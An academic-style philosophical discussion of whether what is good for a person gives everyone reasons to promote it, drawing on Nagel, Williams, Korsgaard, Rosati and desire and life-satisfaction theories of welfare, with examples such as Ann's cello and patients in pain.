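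The word "sake" can refer to a person's good. In French, one can do something "pour son bien", where "bien" means "good". An analysis of a person's good that used "sake" in this sense would be circular. Rønnow-Rasmussen uses it in another sense, in which the person is where the purpose ends. Suppose that someone looks after a noisy parrot as a favour to its owner, who is on holiday. He buys seed for the parrot, but he does so for the owner's sake. A sceptic may still wonder what favouring something for the owner's sake could be, other than favouring it because it is good for the owner.

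Rønnow-Rasmussen applies the analysis to a case in which two children are drowning and the father of one of them, who is in a boat, can save only one. Saving either child would be equally good, yet it is fitting for the father to want more strongly to save his own. If we recognise only simple goodness, and measure it by how strongly one should want something, this seems to imply that saving his child is better. Rønnow-Rasmussen's solution is that saving his child is also good *for the father*. An old friend watching from the shore could have a reason to want the rescue for the father's sake. The father should act for his child's sake, but Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks he also has a weaker reason to want the rescue for his own sake.

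The father's old friend may have a reason of this kind, but the analysis leaves open whether a stranger on the shore has one too. The answer affects the case of the prisoner who would enjoy watching a recording of the explosion he caused in a playground. If only the prisoner needs a reason to favour watching it for his own sake, the recording could be good for him even if his guard has no reason to show it. If everyone must have such a reason, then either the guard has one or the recording isn't good for the prisoner. Only this second, stronger version of the analysis supports the promotion premise, and someone who doubts the premise would have no reason to accept that version.

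A subjectivist about value could define welfare by what people actually want for someone's sake, without claiming that they have reasons to want it. On this view, playing is good for Ann, relative to her sister, if her sister actually favours it for Ann's sake. It could be bad for Ann relative to a neighbour who dreads, for her sake, how she will take her slow progress. The subjectivist can discount attitudes that rest on a mistake, for instance if Ann's sister favours lessons because she wrongly believes the teacher is patient. But there is no further question about who is right. If Ben has no attitude that bears on Ann's playing, then relative to him it is neither good nor bad for her. And although Ann's sister wants her to play, it doesn't follow that she has any reason to want this. So if the accounts in this section support the promotion premise, they do so through the claim that people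 *should* want things for Ann's sake, not through the attitude alone.

### The value of the person

Connie Rosati builds the value of the person into her account of welfare. In *Welfare and Rational Fit*, she takes "good for" to be a reason-giving relation of fit between something that can benefit and a valuable being who can benefit from it. The thing must suit the person, but she may also come to suit it, as Ann might by practising. In a longer treatment, Rosati (2007) argues that the value of this relation comes from the value of persons, and that it gives agent-neutral reasons.

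This answers Regan, who thought that a value relative to Abel couldn't give Cain a reason to care about it. Unlike Moore, Rosati doesn't think "good for Abel" contains "simply good". But she thinks Abel himself is valuable, and that this gives Cain a reason to care about what suits him. If bacteria lack this kind of value, her view also explains why nobody has a reason to do what is good for them. Rosati thinks we use a different notion of "good for" when we speak of what is good for trees or artefacts.

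Several philosophers resisted Rosati's claim that welfare gives everyone reasons. Kraut objected that each of us needs help from only a few people. Rosati replies that everyone can have a reason to promote a person's good even if most of them have better reasons to do something else. It makes sense for people to look after those they know well, and to help others indirectly by supporting public services or giving to charity. There is also usually a good reason to let people pursue their own good, because outsiders know less about it and may undermine their autonomy. None of this shows that outsiders have no reason at all to promote a person's good, so Rosati's reply to Kraut seems good.

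David Sobel suggested that someone who believes in "good for" can choose whether to say that it gives agent-neutral reasons. Rosati disagrees, because ordinary moral thought seems to presuppose that other people's good makes some claim on us. She doubts that a purely prudential notion would interest even the person whose good it was. But Ann could surely be interested in what would make her own life better, even if she thought that strangers had no reason to help. Ordinary thought may be good evidence that the promotion premise is true, but it is weaker evidence that the premise is part of what "good for" means. An egoist could say that ordinary people are right about what benefits Ann but wrong to think that this gives Ben a reason to help her.

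The case of Ann, who is depressed, raises a further problem for Rosati. Ann believes that playing would be good for her and that she doesn't matter. These beliefs are inconsistent if only valuable beings can have a welfare, but consistent on Darwall's account. Rosati might say that Ann is confused, or is using "good for me" in a thinner sense. Rosati accepts that if persons turned out not to be valuable, there might be no such property as being good for a person. But Regan, who sees no special worth in persons, can tell as well as anyone that Ann's evenings are better for her when she plays.

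This is a reason to keep the two claims apart. A theory of welfare implies that playing benefits Ann, and a separate claim about Ann's importance implies that her benefit should matter to Ben. Rønnow-Rasmussen leaves the person's value out of his analysis for a related reason. We may often want things for people because we think highly of them, but things can be good or bad for bad people too. Darwall could agree with this, since he thinks people matter simply because they are persons.

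Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, rejects the assumption, shared by Darwall and Rosati, that what is good for people matters because people matter. One argument for this assumption draws an analogy with things that are merely useful. Spreading misinformation about an election may help the white nationalist cause, but this is no reason to spread it, because the cause is evil. So being useful for an end gives us a reason only if the end is good. Likewise, what is good for a person would give us a reason only if the person is valuable. Theunissen once accepted that conclusion, but now thinks the analogy fails. If a painting enriches or consoles someone, that fully explains why looking at it is good, and we don't have to add that the person is valuable.

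Theunissen still thinks that people are valuable, but she explains their value in terms of their welfare. People can value things, in the sense of having aims that shape their lives. They live well by valuing the right things in the right way, and living well is good for them. So Ann is valuable because she can be good for herself.

This works only if welfare has some ethical content, since otherwise a capacity for valuing cruelty could make someone valuable. Theunissen finds it surprising to suppose that people benefit from enjoying another person's oppression. She also describes a friend who gets in touch only when he needs something. We wish he would take a real interest in us, partly because it would be better for *him*, since he is missing the pleasure of friendship. This helps Darwall with some of Fletcher's cases about virtue, though probably not with the case of the man who should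 confess.

If Theunissen is right, the claim that Ann is worth caring for does belong to a theory of welfare. But it is then less clear why Ann's value should matter to Ben, because it consists in what she can be for herself. Theunissen considers this objection and replies that the things that make a life go well are recognisable as good for human beings in general. Nagel thought someone's ambition to climb Kilimanjaro gave reasons only to the climber. Theunissen thinks anyone can appreciate the skill, trust and self-reliance that the climb involves, and that others therefore have a reason to support it. Similarly, Ben can see that playing the cello would use abilities that are good for people to use.

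But an egoist could appreciate all of this and still ask why he should help. Theunissen's answer depends on the principle that if we can recognise something as a general form of human good, it gives all of us reasons. She takes the principle from Nagel, who first applied it to pleasure and pain.

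## Pain, and whether any reasons hold for everyone

Pain is the easiest case for the promotion premise. If Ann burns her hand, hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists can all agree that this is bad for her, and few people would say that a stranger with burn ointment had no reason to offer it. Nagel finds it self-evident that pain gives everyone a reason. He has trouble finding anything more certain to support this claim, so he tries to show how strange it would be to deny it.

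### Nagel's argument

The argument is about pleasures and pains that are mostly sensory, such as burns and headaches. We undergo these pains passively and want them to stop without having decided to. The misery of losing an election is different, because it depends on having wanted to win, and someone could ask whether the office was worth wanting. For sensory pain, the argument goes roughly like this:

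1. When we consider people from a standpoint detached from anyone's particular values, there are three main hypotheses about their pain. It gives nobody a reason, it gives a reason only to the person who is in pain, or it gives everyone a reason.
2. It is not credible that pain gives nobody a reason. We would have to deny that people have a reason not to put their hands on a hot stove.
3. If pain gives a reason only to the person who is in pain, I have a reason to take aspirin for my headache, but there is no reason for me to have an aspirin.
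4. This would be peculiar, and we would need an explanation of it.
5. The explanation can't be that my relief matters only because of some project of mine. I didn't adopt the aim of getting rid of my headache. I want it to stop because it is bad.
6. No other explanation seems to be available.
7. So the most reasonable hypothesis is that pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop.

Line 3 is consistent, though it sounds like a contradiction. A reason for me to take an aspirin is a reason for me to do something, whereas a reason for me to have one is a reason for something to happen, and anybody could act on it by passing me the bottle. People often have reasons of the first sort when there are none of the second. Each player in a chess final has a reason to win, but there may be no reason why one of them rather than the other should be champion. So the combination is not peculiar in general,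 and if it is peculiar for pain, that is because of what pain is like and because wanting to be rid of it is not a personal project like wanting to win at chess.

Nagel illustrates this with patients in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One patient understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why the man groaning in the next bed has a reason to take one. But he asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want his neighbour to have one. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own, and that gives the patient a reason to want it relieved.

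Our judgement about the case could depend partly on the fact that the two men have been through the same fire and are lying a few feet apart. Nagel mentions elsewhere in the lectures that distress in the same room may make a special claim on us. But suppose the groaning man is in another country, and the first patient only reads about him in a newspaper. It still seems odd to say that the patient has no reason to want someone to give the groaning man a painkiller. Distance may affect how strong the reason is, and it certainly affects what the patient can do.

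This doesn't prove the conclusion, and Nagel doesn't claim that it does. He borrows Hume's example of a man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. This man need not have contradicted himself or made a factual mistake, but Nagel thinks that he is unreasonable and that his preference is objectively wrong. It is logically possible that burns give reasons only to the people who are burned, but Nagel thinks we would need a justification for believing this, and he can think of only two. One is that pain plays an essential part in some cosmic order, which makes it good or at least neutral. The other is a demonstration that there cannot be agent-neutral reasons.

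An opponent may object that Nagel puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since the agent-relative hypothesis is more modest and still explains why people take aspirin. Nagel replies that we don't have to choose the weakest principle that fits what we start from, just as we don't when we form beliefs about the physical world. This seems right, but it means the argument has little to offer someone who thinks carefully about the hospital and doesn't find the patient's question crazy.

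Nagel concludes from the argument that if you and a stranger are both injured, his pain is much worse than yours, and you have one dose of painkiller, you should give it to him. But the promotion premise implies only that you have *some* reason to. Nagel holds that the value of relieving pain is agent-neutral "at least in part", so a person could accept his argument and still think that your own pain gives you an additional reason, perhaps strong enough to let you keep the dose. The argument also doesn't establish the promotion premise for every kind of benefit, since Nagel doesn't extend it to personal ambitions or to the satisfaction of preferences in general.

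### Reasons that depend on desires

Bernard Williams comes close to giving the demonstration that Nagel asks for. In *Internal and External Reasons*, he distinguishes two interpretations of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is true only if the action would serve a motive that the person has, or could reach by deliberating from their existing motives. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams argues that only internal claims are ever true.

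He doesn't think that every desire gives a person a reason. If a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin, he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, although he thinks he has. Someone can also have a reason without knowing it, if learning some fact would move him. Deliberation can change what people want, too. A man may lose interest in a plan when he imagines it in detail, and imagination can also give him new desires.

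Williams's main example of an external claim comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose the family say there is a reason for him to join, even though nothing in his present motives could lead him to agree.

Williams argues that if this really is a reason, Owen must be able to act on it, and if he did, it would help explain why he joined. But it was supposed to be a reason even while he had no motive to join, so the fact that he has this reason can't explain his joining by itself. He would also have to come to believe that he has it and be moved by that belief. A stirring speech from his grandfather might bring this about, but that wouldn't show that the family were right. They need to claim that he would be moved if he deliberated correctly. Yet deliberation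 has to start from motives he already has, so he has an internal reason to join if those motives could lead him to it, and otherwise he has no motive from which to reach that conclusion.

Suppose the patient in Nagel's hospital is like Owen. He doesn't care about the groaning man, and no amount of clear thinking or vivid imagination would make him care. On Williams's view, he has no reason to want the man to have a painkiller. We can call him selfish or cruel, and we can say it would be better if he cared. But Williams thinks it is "bluff" to suggest he is irrational.

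Nagel doesn't accuse the patient of inconsistency either, and could call him selfish. They disagree about whether the patient is also overlooking a reason to want his neighbour to have relief.

Williams thinks that someone who needs medicine has no reason to take it if he truly has no interest in his health, even after deliberating without false beliefs. So Williams's view is not a form of egoism, and he would reject both the promotion premise and its agent-relative rival, on which what is good for a person gives *her* a reason to pursue it. When Ann is depressed, she has a reason to play the cello only if playing would serve a motive that she still has or could reach by deliberating. Pain is unusual mainly because almost everyone in pain wants it to stop.

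Subjectivists can still say that most people have a reason to help strangers in pain. Williams counts loyalties, patterns of emotion and unselfish projects among a person's motives. If Ben would rather strangers didn't suffer, Ann's burn gives him a reason to help her. He need not be trying to satisfy his desire or make himself feel better. As Hutcheson observed, if pity aimed only at getting rid of our own discomfort, we would shut our eyes or run away. Subjectivists can agree with Hutcheson, because they think Ann's burn gives Ben a reason because of his desire, but that he cares about the burn itself.

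Williams can also allow that some people who seem indifferent have a reason to help, because they would care if they pictured what a burn is like. He thinks there is no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, so it may often be unclear whether a callous person has a reason to help. He also thinks we have reason to encourage unselfish dispositions in people, partly because we have such dispositions ourselves.

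A Humean might appeal instead to a point of view that people can share, from which anybody's burn looks bad. But this gives Ben a reason only if he cares about how things look from that point of view. A more ambitious subjectivist could look for things that help satisfy any desire. Knowledge is useful for almost every project, so perhaps nearly everyone has some reason to want it. But relieving a stranger's headache does not seem useful to a man who cares only about finishing his stamp collection.

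These replies give most people a reason, and perhaps that is all we need in practice. But they don't give one to the patient whom nothing could motivate, and Nagel was asking about him as much as anyone else.

Williams's argument may not refute Nagel, though, because it depends on what counts as deliberating correctly. Nagel thinks that each of us can't help viewing himself as one person among others, and that judging pain to be bad from that standpoint already involves some motivation. If every rational person can deliberate in this way, everyone can get from his present motives to wanting the groaning man's pain to stop, and pain would then give everyone an *internal* reason. Williams would probably say that this standpoint moves only those who already care about what they see from it. Owen's case doesn't help us decide between them, because family honour never seemed to have the authority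 that pain seems to have. Nagel could add that we are surer that the groaning man's pain matters than we are of any theory of deliberation.

### Reasons that people share

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, agrees with Nagel that other people's pain gives us reasons, but disagrees about where those reasons come from. She distinguishes two ways a value could be agent-neutral. On the view she calls Objective Realism, the value exists whether or not anyone values anything, and it gives everyone reasons. On Intersubjectivism, which she prefers, a value begins as one person's own, and others come to share it because of how they regard that person.

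Nagel remarks in his later book *The View from Nowhere* that pain "has, so to speak, a life of its own". Korsgaard thinks we can do without this idea, since the groaning man's pain can be bad for everyone *because* it is bad for him.

This difference may affect how we compare the pains of different people. Suppose a nurse has time to visit only one of two wards. The first has one patient and the second has two, and all three are in equally severe pain. If each pain is bad in itself, it is natural to think that two are worse than one. But Korsgaard points out that the sum of two people's pains isn't bad for anyone, and she doesn't believe that we can add different people's reasons together. Most of us would think the nurse should go to the second ward, which is hard to explain without some kind of addition. This is a problem for Korsgaard's own view, but not for every view on which reasons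 are shared, because, as she notes, an Intersubjectivist could consistently allow adding.

In her Tanner lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard concedes that consistency doesn't require Ben to share Ann's reasons, since egoists can be consistent. She thinks egoists are wrong to suppose that reasons could be private, so that one person's reasons give no one else a reason to act. She compares reasons to meanings, which she thinks can't be private either.

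Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to communicate. If I call a sensation "S", and the only test of whether something is S is whether I feel like calling it S, then I can't be wrong, and so "S" doesn't mean anything. Korsgaard argues that reasons also have to be things we can get wrong. When I make something a reason for myself, one part of me lays down a law that another part can disobey. *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel's comment on her lectures, describes the kind of reflection she has in mind, in which a person notices a desire and asks whether it is really a reason. Korsgaard argues that if I can bind myself by such a law, I must be able to bind you too.

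Korsgaard thinks ordinary life supports this. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me and will probably feel you owe me an excuse. Suppose that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor had a reason to stop. He would have that reason because you are a person. The stranger is a person too, so you have the same reason to stop. You could escape the argument only by hearing the question as noise, which she thinks is impossible if you know the language.

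The comparison with meaning shows that we can communicate reasons, but it is less clear that it shows we must share them. In a game of chess, I may understand my opponent's reason to attack my king well enough to predict his next move, but it doesn't give me a reason to let him. Similarly, the tormentor might understand exactly why the stranger wants him to stop without thereby having a reason to stop. Korsgaard could reply that chess players have agreed to be opponents, and that we normally need a reason *not* to take other people's reasons into account. That is a fair description of how most of us live, but like Nagel, she is then assuming that indifference needs explaining and concern doesn't. In the 1993 paper, she admits that she hasn't explained why the tormentor must recognise the stranger as a person. The lectures offer the explanation that he already does so in hearing the stranger's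 words as words. Even so, he might recognise the stranger as a person and still think that the stranger's reasons are not his.

Although Korsgaard subtitled the paper an attack on the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral values, she accepts that every reason is one or the other. If Ann's pain gives everyone a reason to help her, that reason is agent-neutral as this report uses the term. So her view, if true, supports the promotion premise for pain, and something like that premise in other cases. A mountaineer, for example, can tell us about the views and about overcoming her fears. Korsgaard thinks that we should help people with projects like climbing out of respect for *them*, without first having to decide that their projects are valuable.

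But Korsgaard doubts that morality is mainly about promoting things. In one of Nagel's examples, you need a car to get your injured friends to hospital, and could make a frightened woman tell you where her keys are by twisting her grandchild's arm. Nagel thinks that any special reason not to do this is agent-relative, because it is a reason for you not to twist the arm and not just a reason to minimise arm-twisting. Korsgaard objects that if the reason belonged only to you, it would be none of the child's business whether you acted on it, yet the child can surely complain. If Korsgaard is right, pain gives other people the reason that the promotion premise describes and also others that it doesn't.

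### Whose desires?

Subjectivism about reasons and desire theories of welfare can appeal to different people's attitudes, though they are easy to confuse because both explain something by what people want. If Ann is burned, whether the burn is bad for her may depend on her own attitudes, while whether Ben has a reason to help her may depend on his.

The word "internalism" adds to the confusion because philosophers use it for views of both kinds. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) defends an internalist constraint on welfare, on which something is now good for a person in itself only if she responds to it positively, or would if she were aware of it. Hawkins gives the example of Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, finds it draining, and sees no value in it beyond the pay. It is hard to believe that writing is good for Samia in itself. The constraint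 concerns what benefits Samia, and leaves open whether her editor has any reason to find her a job she would like better.

We can cross the two questions and ask, for each combination of answers, what a stranger has reason to do for Ann.

| | All of an agent's reasons depend on the agent's own desires | Some reasons do not depend on the agent's desires |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's welfare depends on Ann's attitudes** | The stranger has reason to help Ann get what she wants, or avoid what she dislikes, only if this serves some desire of his own. | The stranger can have reason to help Ann get what she wants, or avoid what she dislikes, whatever he himself wants. |
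| **Ann's welfare does not depend on Ann's attitudes** | The stranger has reason to help Ann get what is good for her, whether or not she wants it, only if this serves some desire of his own. | The stranger can have reason to help Ann get what is good for her, whether or not she wants it and whatever he himself wants. |

Suppose that treating Ann's burn would serve nothing the stranger wants or could come to want by deliberating. If all his reasons depend on his desires, he has no reason to treat it, whether the burn is bad for her because she hates it or because pain is bad for everybody. If some of his reasons don't depend on his desires, he may have a reason to treat it under either account of why it is bad for her. So whether a reason can hold for everyone depends on the theory of reasons (the columns), not the theory of welfare (the rows).

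The theories of welfare in the rows do affect what the stranger should aim at if he has a reason to promote Ann's welfare. If he can teach her astronomy, but she is not and never will be interested in it, an objective-list theorist may think that this would benefit her, while a desire theorist will not.

The views in the right-hand column allow the stranger to have a reason to help Ann, but not all of them give him one. An egoist belongs in this column if he thinks that people have reason to look after themselves whether or not they want to, yet his view gives the stranger no reason to help. On the views in the left-hand column, everyone might have a reason to help Ann, because every human being might have some sympathy for people with burns. But each person would have that reason only as long as he had the sympathy. Only the views in the right-hand column allow for a reason that people have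 whatever they are like.

### If pain is bad because we dislike it

Nagel's argument may seem to depend on the bottom row of the table. He thinks we want pain to stop because it is bad, but many philosophers think our wanting it to stop is what makes it bad.

In *Pain and Evil* (1964), Hare argues that pain is a distinct sensation, not simply warmth or pressure that has become too intense for us to like. If so, someone could have the sensation without disliking it, and Hare thinks he has had this experience himself. Suppose that a drug leaves the sensation of Ann's burn unchanged, but she no longer minds it at all. It is hard to see why the sensation is then bad for her, or why anyone should want it to stop.

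Kahane argues in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that this doesn't show that pain is bad only *because* people dislike it. Pain might be bad only *when* people dislike it, and yet be bad because of what it feels like. Similarly, a concert does Ann good only if she is awake, but it is the music that does her good. So Nagel could accept everything Hare describes and still think that what burns feel like gives everyone a reason.

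Even if dislike explains why pain is bad, much of Nagel's argument is unaffected. He denies that pain becomes bad when we *decide* that we want it to stop, but Ann didn't decide to dislike her burn. Nagel himself classes the value of pleasure and pain among those that depend on someone's interests or desires. *Pain's Evils* (2009) groups him with Korsgaard, as holding that pain is bad because of the way it moves us to act. We could therefore rewrite line 5 to say that I want my headache to stop because I can't help disliking it. It would still be peculiar if this gave nobody else any reason to want me to have an aspirin.

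But the explanation of Ben's reason would change. On Nagel's original account, the awfulness of the pain explains both why Ann wants it to stop and why Ben should want this too. If "awful" means only that she strongly dislikes the pain, we need to know why Ben should care that she dislikes it. "She can't bear it" seems a perfectly good answer, but it appeals to Ann's attitude, and an opponent who thinks that other people's attitudes give him no reasons will find it easier to resist than an answer about what burns feel like.

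Unlike both of these accounts, Korsgaard's holds that a sensation is painful because we are inclined to fight it. This explains why nausea, migraine and pinpricks all count as pains though they feel so different, and why lying down can help even though it doesn't change the sensations. She also thinks that pain is the *perception* of a reason, rather than a reason itself, because it is how an animal registers a threat to itself. An animal's cries can therefore obligate us as a person's words can, since they too mean that there is a reason to change its condition.

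This is plausible when Ann's hand is on the stove, but less so when she has a headache that doesn't threaten her at all. On Korsgaard's account, such a headache seems to be a kind of false alarm. Yet Ann has a reason to take an aspirin, and Ben has a reason to give her one, even if they both know nothing is wrong with her.

Grief raises a different difficulty, because many grieving people would refuse a pill that took their grief away, and we may think they are right to. Hookom, in *But What Kind of Badness?*, uses grief to argue that particular pains need not be bad in themselves, and prefers the view that pain is bad on condition that someone wants to be without it. Nagel can reply that he was discussing burns and headaches, and that grief depends on caring about the person who has died. This reply protects his argument, but the argument then leaves out much of what makes people's lives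 go badly.

If Ann's involuntary dislike of her burn gives everyone a reason, we should ask whether any involuntary dislike would. Suppose a man can't help hating the idea of green doors in a distant town that he will never visit. A woman there is about to repaint her door, and he would never find out what colour she chose. His dislike is as involuntary as Ann's, but it doesn't seem to give the woman any reason to choose a colour other than green. Ann, by contrast, dislikes something she is feeling.

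## Satisfied desires and satisfied lives

The man who hates green doors is a problem for the simplest desire theory of welfare, which implies that something bad happens to him whenever someone in the distant town paints a door green. Most desire theorists would not count his desire, since it isn't about his own life. But Ann's desire to play the cello well is about her own life, and we still have to ask whether it gives Ben a reason to help her.

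### Getting what one wants

In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood states the simple theory as the view that it is good in itself for people to get what they want, and bad in itself for them not to. Most desire theorists would agree that fulfilling a stronger desire benefits a person more, but they disagree about whether it also matters how long she has had the desire. A desire is fulfilled when the person gets what she wants, whether or not she feels satisfied. If Ann wants to play well and does, her desire is fulfilled even if she thinks she plays terribly.

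The theory needs some refinement. Someone might want it to snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. If she then has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good, so most desire theorists count only what people want for its own sake. Ill-informed desires are harder to deal with. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many theorists would count only the desires he would have if he vividly appreciated all the facts. But as Griffin pointed out, giving caviar to someone who hasn't acquired a taste for it doesn't benefit him, even if he would want it if he knew more about it. Heathwood suggests more simply that eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad overall, because being ill frustrates so many of his other desires.

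Heathwood also describes an argument from subjectivism about reasons to a desire theory of welfare. Suppose that people have reason only to satisfy their own desires, and that they always have some reason to do what is in their own interest. A desire theory of welfare explains how both could be true. But even if this argument is good, it doesn't show that anyone else has reason to lend Ann a cello, because it connects her welfare only with her own reasons.

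A desire theorist could work out how well a whole life goes by adding up its fulfilled desires, giving more weight to the stronger ones, and subtracting the unfulfilled ones. Parfit calls such theories summative and rejects them using an example about an imaginary drug. If I inject you with this drug, you will wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if you don't fulfil it within an hour, and I will give you all the doses you need. The doses are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. You would rather not be an addict, but this preference is much weaker than your desire each morning for the drug. So a summative theory implies that I benefit you by making you an addict.

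That is hard to believe. Excluding desires that people would prefer not to have doesn't solve the problem, because someone in agony would prefer not to have her desire for the agony to stop, and the agony is certainly bad for her. Parfit therefore prefers a global theory, which counts only a person's desires about her whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. You don't want a life that includes the addiction, so on this theory the injection makes your life worse.

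### Being satisfied with one's life

The life-satisfaction theory looks instead to a person's own judgement of how her life is going overall, which social scientists often ask people to give on a scale from 0 to 10. Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that the theory is really a version of the global desire theory. His argument can be put like this:

1. On a life-satisfaction theory, each person decides what makes her life go well.
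2. On a global desire theory, only her desires about her life as a whole count, and what she wants for her life as a whole is also up to her.
3. The only way to judge how one's life is going overall is to compare it with how one wants it to go overall.
4. So the two theories give the same verdict on every life, and may be the same theory.

Daniel Haybron thinks desire theories and life-satisfaction theories differ because a person can get what she wants without knowing it. If you want there to be cheese on the moon and someone secretly puts some there, you have what you want, but you are no more satisfied than before. Plant replies that either kind of theory can depend only on a person's state of mind or also on the facts. Some desire theorists count only the desires that people believe are satisfied. L. W. Sumner, who defends a life-satisfaction theory, discounts a person's satisfaction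 if it depends on ignorance, such as not knowing that her partner is unfaithful.

Plant's third line is more doubtful. A woman who always wanted a quiet life might have twins and judge that her life is going better than the one she wanted. Plant could say that the woman now wants life with the twins. But she may want it because she has judged it to be good, in which case she wasn't just comparing her life with her desires. Still, the two theories are close enough to share most of their problems.

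One such problem is that if Ann is the authority on how well her life is going, she can apparently make it go as well as possible just by deciding that it is. Plant reports that he has done this himself as a precaution, since it is so easy. A defender could require Ann's judgement to be well informed and free from manipulation, but Plant thinks she could meet both conditions and still judge that her life is going perfectly on the grounds that two is a prime number. Most of us probably can't change our view of our lives at will, but the theory is supposed to apply to anyone who can.

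If everyone has a reason to promote Ann's satisfaction with her life, Ben could act on it by lending her the cello or by persuading her that her life is already splendid without one. Plant thinks believers in the theory should be excited by the idea of encouraging people to rate their lives more highly. Most of us would think that Ben had misunderstood his reason to help Ann if he chose persuasion.

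The theory also has trouble with animals. A dog presumably has no opinion about its life as a whole, so Plant argues that on this theory it has no welfare. We surely have a reason not to set fire to a dog, but a life-satisfaction theorist couldn't derive it from the promotion premise, because on their theory burning the dog wouldn't make it worse off.

### The would-be pianist

Suppose, then, that Ann really does want to play and that playing well would satisfy her. In Nagel's similar example, if he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise, which may be just as strong as his reason to want a headache to go away. Anyone has a reason to want his headache to stop, but other people have very little reason, if any, to care whether he becomes a first-rate pianist.

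Nagel explains this by distinguishing two ways in which the value of something can depend on a desire. Let us write D for "S desires X", H for "S has X", and R(p, Y) for "person p has a reason to promote Y". The two readings are then:

- Neutral reading: for every person p, R(p, if D then H).
- Relative reading: if D, then R(S, H).

On the neutral reading, if S desires X, everyone has a reason to bring it about that S has X. On the relative reading, S's desire gives a reason only to S. Nagel suggests that the neutral reading is right for involuntary desires, such as the desire to be rid of a headache, and the relative reading for desires that people adopt, though he stresses that this is only roughly so.

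Nagel's explanation is that an ambition gets its value from within a particular person's life. Other people can understand why a would-be pianist has reason to practise, but they can't accept that reason as their own unless they come to share the ambition. A headache is different because anyone can see that it is bad, whatever the sufferer's values are. He thinks someone would have to be deranged to believe it mattered impersonally whether they could play all the Beethoven sonatas by heart, and that even their wanting to wouldn't make it matter much.

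But Nagel allows that it matters a little. Achieving an ambition is pleasant and failing is painful, and everyone has some reason to care about other people's pleasure and pain. He also thinks everyone has reason to care whether people have the freedom and the general means to lead their own lives. We can recognise the value of these without sharing anyone's particular aims, as we can with health and food. He denies, though, that people's getting what they want has any neutral value as such.

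We can test this by supposing that Ben has a pill that would make Ann as happy without the cello as she would be playing it, although she would still want to play. If Ben's only reason to lend her the cello were to give her pleasure and spare her frustration, the pill would be as good. Most people would think the cello was better. Nagel might say that the cello also gives Ann the means to lead her life, but he is talking about means in general, and a cello is useful to Ann only because she in particular wants to play it. So if Ben has more reason to lend the cello than to offer the pill, it seems to matter to some extent that Ann gets what she wants, unless playing is worthwhile for some other reason.

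### Changing the desire instead

Surprisingly, on the neutral reading, Ben could do what the principle gives him a reason to do either by lending Ann the cello or by talking her out of wanting to play. This is because "If Ann wants to play, she plays" is true if she plays, but also true if she doesn't want to play. Nagel accepts something like this in one case, since he thinks that if he is incapable of learning the sonatas, it would be better if he didn't want to.

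Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, gives an example in which changing a desire seems right. A teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could improve. Her parents might sensibly try to interest her in painting or sport. But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes all the unsatisfied preferences of anyone plugged into it and gives them very strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will desperately want it to be even. People may object that they strongly prefer to keep their current preferences, but the machine can change that preference first.

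Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues for antifrustrationism, the view that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. It implies that the machine does some good when it deletes unsatisfied preferences but none when it adds satisfied ones. It also explains what is wrong with Parfit's injections. Fulfilling your desire for the drug every morning does you no good, and your wish not to be an addict remains unfulfilled.

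But antifrustrationism also implies that if Ann lost her wish to play, this would be as good as her borrowing the cello and playing it beautifully, as long as her other desires didn't change. And if the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it, as Fehige assumes, an empty world is as good as one in which everybody gets everything they want, and better than one in which even one desire is frustrated. Most people will find this too implausible to accept antifrustrationism, even though it gives the right answer about the drug.

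A desire theorist who accepts the promotion premise could avoid this by adopting a third principle, which Nagel doesn't discuss:

- If D, then for every person p, R(p, H).

This gives everyone a reason to promote S's having X, but only if S desires X. While Ann wants to play, Ben has a reason to promote her playing, and talking her out of it would go against that reason. This is probably what people usually mean when they say we should help others get what they want.

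The principle follows from the promotion premise if what is good for Ann is *playing*, given that she wants to. But a desire theorist could instead say that the combination of wanting to play and playing is good for her. Ben would then also have a reason to create new desires in Ann and satisfy them, as in the injection case. So until a desire theorist says which of these is good for Ann, we don't know what the promotion premise gives Ben a reason to do.

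Zinke suggests that we might satisfy people's actual preferences where we can, and change them only where we can't. This rule fits both the teenager case and the machine case. But Zinke doubts that preference utilitarians can justify it, because they care only about how much preference satisfaction there is, and the rule seems to depend on respect for people's autonomy. The third principle has a similar problem, because it favours the desires people already have without explaining why other people should favour them.

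### Imagining oneself in other people's positions

William James suggested that any creature's demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake. The only possible proof to the contrary, he thought, would be that another creature demanded the opposite. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, print this alongside John Rawls's remark that desires, however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice.

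Like Nagel's argument about pain, James's challenge puts the burden of proof on anyone indifferent to others. But it is less persuasive, because it applies to every demand. If the woman in the distant town has no preference between green and blue, James's view implies that she ought to paint her door blue for the sake of a man she will never meet. Perhaps she might as well, but it's hard to believe she would be overlooking anything if she tossed a coin instead.

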